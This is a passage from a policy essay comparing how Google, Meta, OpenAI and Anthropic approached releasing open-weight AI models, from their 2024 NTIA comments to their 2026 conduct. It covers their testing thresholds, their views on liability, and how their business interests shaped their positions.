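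There is no sign that Google tried to recall downloaded copies of Gemma, so the episode can't show whether a recall would fail. It does show that Google could block access to Gemma on its own website on the day of the complaint but had no comparable control over the copies. Under Google's proposal to hold the party closest to the end use responsible, that party would have been Google on AI Studio, where it served the model to users itself, but someone else for a downloaded copy. Gemma was back on AI Studio by April 2026, when 9to5Google (2026) listed two of the Gemma 4 models there.

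### Whether the "future class" has arrived

When Google wrote to the NTIA, it was already developing a security framework for its frontier models, under which an expert committee would help govern how the weights were accessed and distributed. Google published the Frontier Safety Framework later in 2024. The framework's Critical Capability Levels are Google's closest thing to a public definition of the models it would, by default, not release.

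Google's closed models were approaching one of those levels by 2025. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift 1", a level that concerns help with cyberattacks. Alert thresholds are set below the level itself to give early warning. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It thought models developed before the next round of testing were unlikely to reach the other levels.

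That response makes sense for a model on Google's servers. For an open model, Google would have to do the testing and mitigation before release, and any safeguards would have to survive fine-tuning. Google's reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 did not state the obvious rule, which would be to withhold the weights of a model that reaches a critical level, or perhaps even an alert threshold. Its only promise was to share models when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, which is close to what it said in 2024.

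Outsiders can't easily tell how close Gemma 4 is to the alert threshold. Gemma 2 overtook Gemini 1.0 Ultra on some dangerous-capability tests within a year of Ultra's release. If Gemma still trails Gemini by about that long, the 31B model could be close to the cyber skills that triggered the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a guess from one earlier case, and a cyber score for Gemma 4 would settle it. Since Gemini triggered the alert, Google can also no longer infer that Gemma is safe in this respect from a clean result for its best model.

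Judging by the Zhipu model, the future class of open-weight models has probably arrived, but Gemma does not lead it. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 1,475 and Gemma 4 31B scored 1,451 in June 2026 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1,508, which implies that people would prefer its answer to Gemma's about 58% of the time. The leaderboard measures how much people like the answers, so it can't show which models are dangerous.

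Google's conduct is weak evidence of how firmly it holds to the presumption. It has kept its strongest Gemini models closed, as the presumption would require if they were dangerous enough, but it also sells access to them, so it would have good reason to keep them closed even if they were harmless. Google would give clearer evidence if it finished a Gemma model, wanted to publish it, and then held it back because of the evaluation results.

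## How Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

When Google wrote to the NTIA, it gave away small models and sold access to its best one. Meta was more open than Google, and OpenAI was less so. In March 2024, anyone could download Meta's main language model, Llama 2, whereas OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without releasing the weights. Both companies saw a place for open and closed models. Meta mostly worried that the government would restrict open models, while OpenAI wanted developers to test very expensive models for catastrophic risks before releasing them in any form.

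### Meta's case against restrictions

Meta presented open models as an American national interest in its 48-page comment. When the NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta named the risk that the US might restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them. It reasoned that developers around the world build on whatever models they can get, so the country that supplies those models spreads its values and gains influence over the rules. Meta compared this to 5G, where unclear US rules on working with the Chinese company Huawei discouraged American companies from helping to set standards and made it easier for Huawei to dominate.

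This argument is about the downsides of restrictions and doesn't address how dangerous any particular model is. Meta was right to expect strong foreign competition. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. But American developers had been free to publish their weights the whole time, so US restrictions can't have caused the gap.

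Meta also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security" because insiders can leak the weights, hackers can steal them, and users can get around the safeguards on an API. If a closed model's weights get out, Meta said, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage, whereas many outsiders have already studied an open model. Meta also expected open models to match closed ones soon anyway. Its example, that Llama 2 had beaten GPT-3, was weak because GPT-3 was three years older, but the gap between open and closed models has since shrunk to months.

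The argument shows that closed weights are not perfectly safe, but not that they are as risky as public ones, because theft is only a possibility and a thief may well keep the copy private. Meta conceded that a determined, well-resourced actor could defeat any method it knew of for regaining control of public weights.

Meta concluded that policy should focus on deploying every model responsibly, not on whether a developer releases the weights. It used phishing as an example. A fraudulent email does harm only when someone acts on it, so stronger login checks help no matter what wrote the email, and language models can help detect it. This approach works for phishing because defenders can still intervene after the email is written, which may not be possible with other harms.

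Meta told the NTIA that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and gave the example of Audiobox, its model for generating speech and other sounds. Meta published a demo and a research paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. For highly advanced models, Meta thought it might be appropriate to give researchers access for a period before a wider release. Meta had therefore withheld weights over a much less severe harm than those behind Google's proposed presumption against release. But Meta wanted to decide case by case rather than set a default for a class of models, as Google proposed.

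### Meta on testing, liability and legislation

Meta said that more than 350 people had attacked Llama 2 to find its weaknesses, and that it had also tested whether the model could help with weapons. But it thought it was too early for the government to require particular tests, because experts did not agree on how to measure the risks. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to standardise the tests so that thresholds could then be set. Like Google, it rejected training compute as a measure of risk.

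Meta's position on liability was close to Google's but vaguer. Meta asked for a clear division of responsibility among the company that trains a model, those who adapt and deploy it, and the people who use it, "with a focus on end-use". Unlike Google, it did not say that the deployer should usually be liable.

Meta advised against "hard law" for the time being, but asked for bipartisan federal AI legislation, partly to avoid a patchwork of rules across the US. The two requests would be consistent if Congress wrote only common standards into law and left binding duties until later. Meta did not specify what the law should require of it.

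### What Meta did next

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, continued to argue for openness in 2024 but did not commit to it unconditionally. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, but said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make open-sourcing unsafe. On July 30, 2025, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

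In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike the Llama models before it. *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, in The Decoder, reported that selected users would get a private preview through an API. Meta based its decision to launch on several layers of safeguards, according to its safety report.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models that Fortune (2026) described as small enough for a laptop. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg warned that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk (Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Avoiding such delays would rule out much of what Google suggested in 2024, since a trial period behind an API could easily last longer than a month. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review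 whether models met them. This is a stronger check than Meta described to the NTIA, though it is still internal.

A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed in October, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called it the most capable US open-weight model to date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Meta gave this version extra safety training against misuse because it would run without the safeguards of a hosted system. The extra training is sensible, though fine-tuning could undo it.

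The licence prohibits some uses, and a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert expected that many people would ignore the terms and that Meta would pursue only the worst violations. Days before this release, Meta had unveiled its stronger Muse Wonder models, which are closed. Meta therefore had roughly the same arrangement as Google had in 2024, with its best models closed and weaker ones open.

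### OpenAI's path from GPT-2 to the API

OpenAI (2024) began its comment by describing how it released GPT-2, which it had built in 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI did not know whether people would use it for things like phishing. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones later so that it could look for problems after each stage. It saw no significant misuse and eventually released the full weights.

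A year later, OpenAI offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API. It said at the time that sales would help pay for its research and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It continued to publish the weights of some other models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

OpenAI's best evidence for the API was that it and Microsoft had recently detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

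OpenAI was right about that, but it did not tell the NTIA how much the models had helped the hackers or whether the hackers had simply moved to another tool. The case is good evidence that closed weights give a developer control, but much weaker evidence of how much harm that control prevents.

### A cost threshold and a risk ceiling

OpenAI proposed that developers assess any model, open or closed, for catastrophic risks if it cost on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models because they seemed much less likely to be dangerous, and because the assessment could take up a substantial part of a small developer's budget.

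Cost is easy to check, but a cost threshold has the same weakness that Google and Meta saw in compute thresholds. The threshold would have exempted Llama 2, whose training cost a small fraction of the threshold amount. That exemption would probably have been harmless in 2024. It gets riskier as developers learn to produce the same capabilities for less money, because a fixed threshold would miss a cheaper model that matched older, more expensive ones.

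OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to rate the risk of each of its own models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous operation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It promised not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium or lower.

This promise is stricter for open-weight models than it looks, because safeguards often don't survive an open release, as OpenAI acknowledged. The developer of a High-risk open model would therefore have few ways to lower its rating. In effect, the promise limited what OpenAI could release openly, arguably more firmly than Google's presumption, which a good enough case could overcome. OpenAI did not describe the promise this way, and it rated none of its models as especially risky at the time. It did say that testers should fine-tune a model as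 an attacker might before its weights are published.

OpenAI also expected the frontier capabilities of the time to eventually spread widely, whatever any one developer did, so it wanted governments to make society more resilient. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to new models to improve their defences, and companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. If a model posed severe risks, its developer might warn defenders and temporarily limit access, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until there is a fix.

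This has a big advantage over controlling releases because it also helps against stolen and foreign models. But defenders would have to be quick, since a delay by one developer only helps until someone else publishes a similar model, which by 2026 could take just a few months.

### What OpenAI did next

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Before the release, it ran the kind of test it had recommended to the NTIA, fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model stayed below the High level in both areas and performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI published these findings, whereas Google has described a similar test for Gemma without giving scores.

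OpenAI's public stance was harder to follow in the summer of 2026. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI, Meta and Google then signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, and argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. A company can consistently believe in the risks and oppose restrictions, and OpenAI had said much the same in 2024, but the article and the letter give very different impressions of what it wanted from Washington.

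### Anthropic's position, from other occasions

No Anthropic comment on the 2024 request has been found, though the company may have submitted one. Its known comment to the NTIA, sent in June 2023, answered a different request, on AI accountability.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* called for much more regulation than Google, Meta or OpenAI did a year later. Anthropic wanted the law to require that outside experts attack advanced systems before release, and it wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their government. It said a developer should halt deployment and notify regulators if a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic opposed making developers liable for everything. It thought liability could depend on how much each party had customised the model, how carefully it had vetted its users, and what the model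 was used for.

Anthropic made its fullest statement on open weights on July 27, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a post on the company's website why it had declined to sign an industry letter. The letter was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

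Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supported keeping advanced chips out of China, deterring large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

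Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access favours defenders. He feared that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This objection is strong for biology but weaker for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions before each release.

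He also admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without that cooperation, an American law would stop a dangerous American release, but anyone could still download a dangerous Chinese model.

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and there is no sign that it has published the weights of any of them. It has therefore never had to show what test results it would accept before releasing a model's weights.

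### The four positions side by side

The entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI describe their 2024 comments. The Anthropic entries come from 2023 and 2026, so they are not answers to the same request.

| Question | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as open? | Weights that people can get for free, on a scale with five levels of access | Weights available for research and commercial use, under a licence | No formal definition; contrasts public weights with API access | No formal definition; describes models that cost users only the computing |
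| Which models need testing? | Frontier models, with more tests above capability thresholds | All, in proportion to risk, but with no required tests yet | Those costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more | All sufficiently capable models, by law |
| Should some weights stay closed? | Yes, by default, if capabilities are dangerous enough | Sometimes, case by case | Yes, in effect, if the risk stays above Medium | It depends on the test results |
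| Who answers for misuse? | Usually the deployer closest to the end use | Responsibility divided along the chain, with a focus on end use | Not addressed | Developers, deployers and users, depending on the case (2023) |
| What should government do? | Hold off on restrictions until definitions are clearer; help set thresholds | Minimise restrictions; develop common standards, then legislate | Improve risk tests; strengthen society's defences; stay flexible | Require testing; limit chip sales to China; deter distillation; no ban |

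The companies agreed more about the technology than about who should decide whether to release a model. None denied that publishing weights gives up control, and each accepted that some models could be too dangerous to release, at least without better safeguards. But in 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI left most of the decision to developers for the time being. Only Anthropic clearly wanted the law to require testing before release.

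Google may also have changed its position since then. The letter it signed in July 2026 favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" over the assumption that closed systems are safer by default, which Google had proposed in 2024 for the most dangerous models. It could still hold both views if a test result counts as demonstrating harm, but the assumption would be useless if the harm had to occur first.

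### Stated reasons and business interests

Each company asked for something that suited its business. Meta was open about this. In a 2024 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not want to depend on "a competitor's closed ecosystem" that could limit what it built. Releasing free models helps Meta avoid that dependence, and costs it less than it would cost a company that makes its money by selling access. Meta also told the NTIA that releasing a model openly might not always make business sense, given the cost of training.

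Meta's later conduct fits that remark well. It closed its weights when it had a model that could compete with the best, after its previous one, Llama 4, had been "widely panned as a dud". But Meta had also begun to warn about the safety of opening more powerful systems, so the timing doesn't show whether it acted for commercial or safety reasons. Its return to open weights doesn't show this either, since by then it had a stronger closed model to keep for itself.

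OpenAI said in 2020 that its API was partly a way to earn money. OpenAI's cost threshold would have put the burden of testing on large companies, including itself, which counts against the idea that it wanted rules to hold back small rivals. Its release of gpt-oss is some evidence that it sincerely supported open weights, but the models it gave away were weaker than the ones it sold.

Anthropic faced the most direct accusation, that it wanted a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei agreed that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies, but said he opposed it because it would not address the danger. That answers the accusation about a ban well, but the measures he did support would still help Anthropic, because limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors.

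The same tests would also affect developers differently. If a hosted model does badly, its developer can add safeguards and still launch it, while the developer of an open model may have to keep the weights closed. Anthropic would benefit from that difference, but the difference is real, and a fair test would have to account for it even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in the result.
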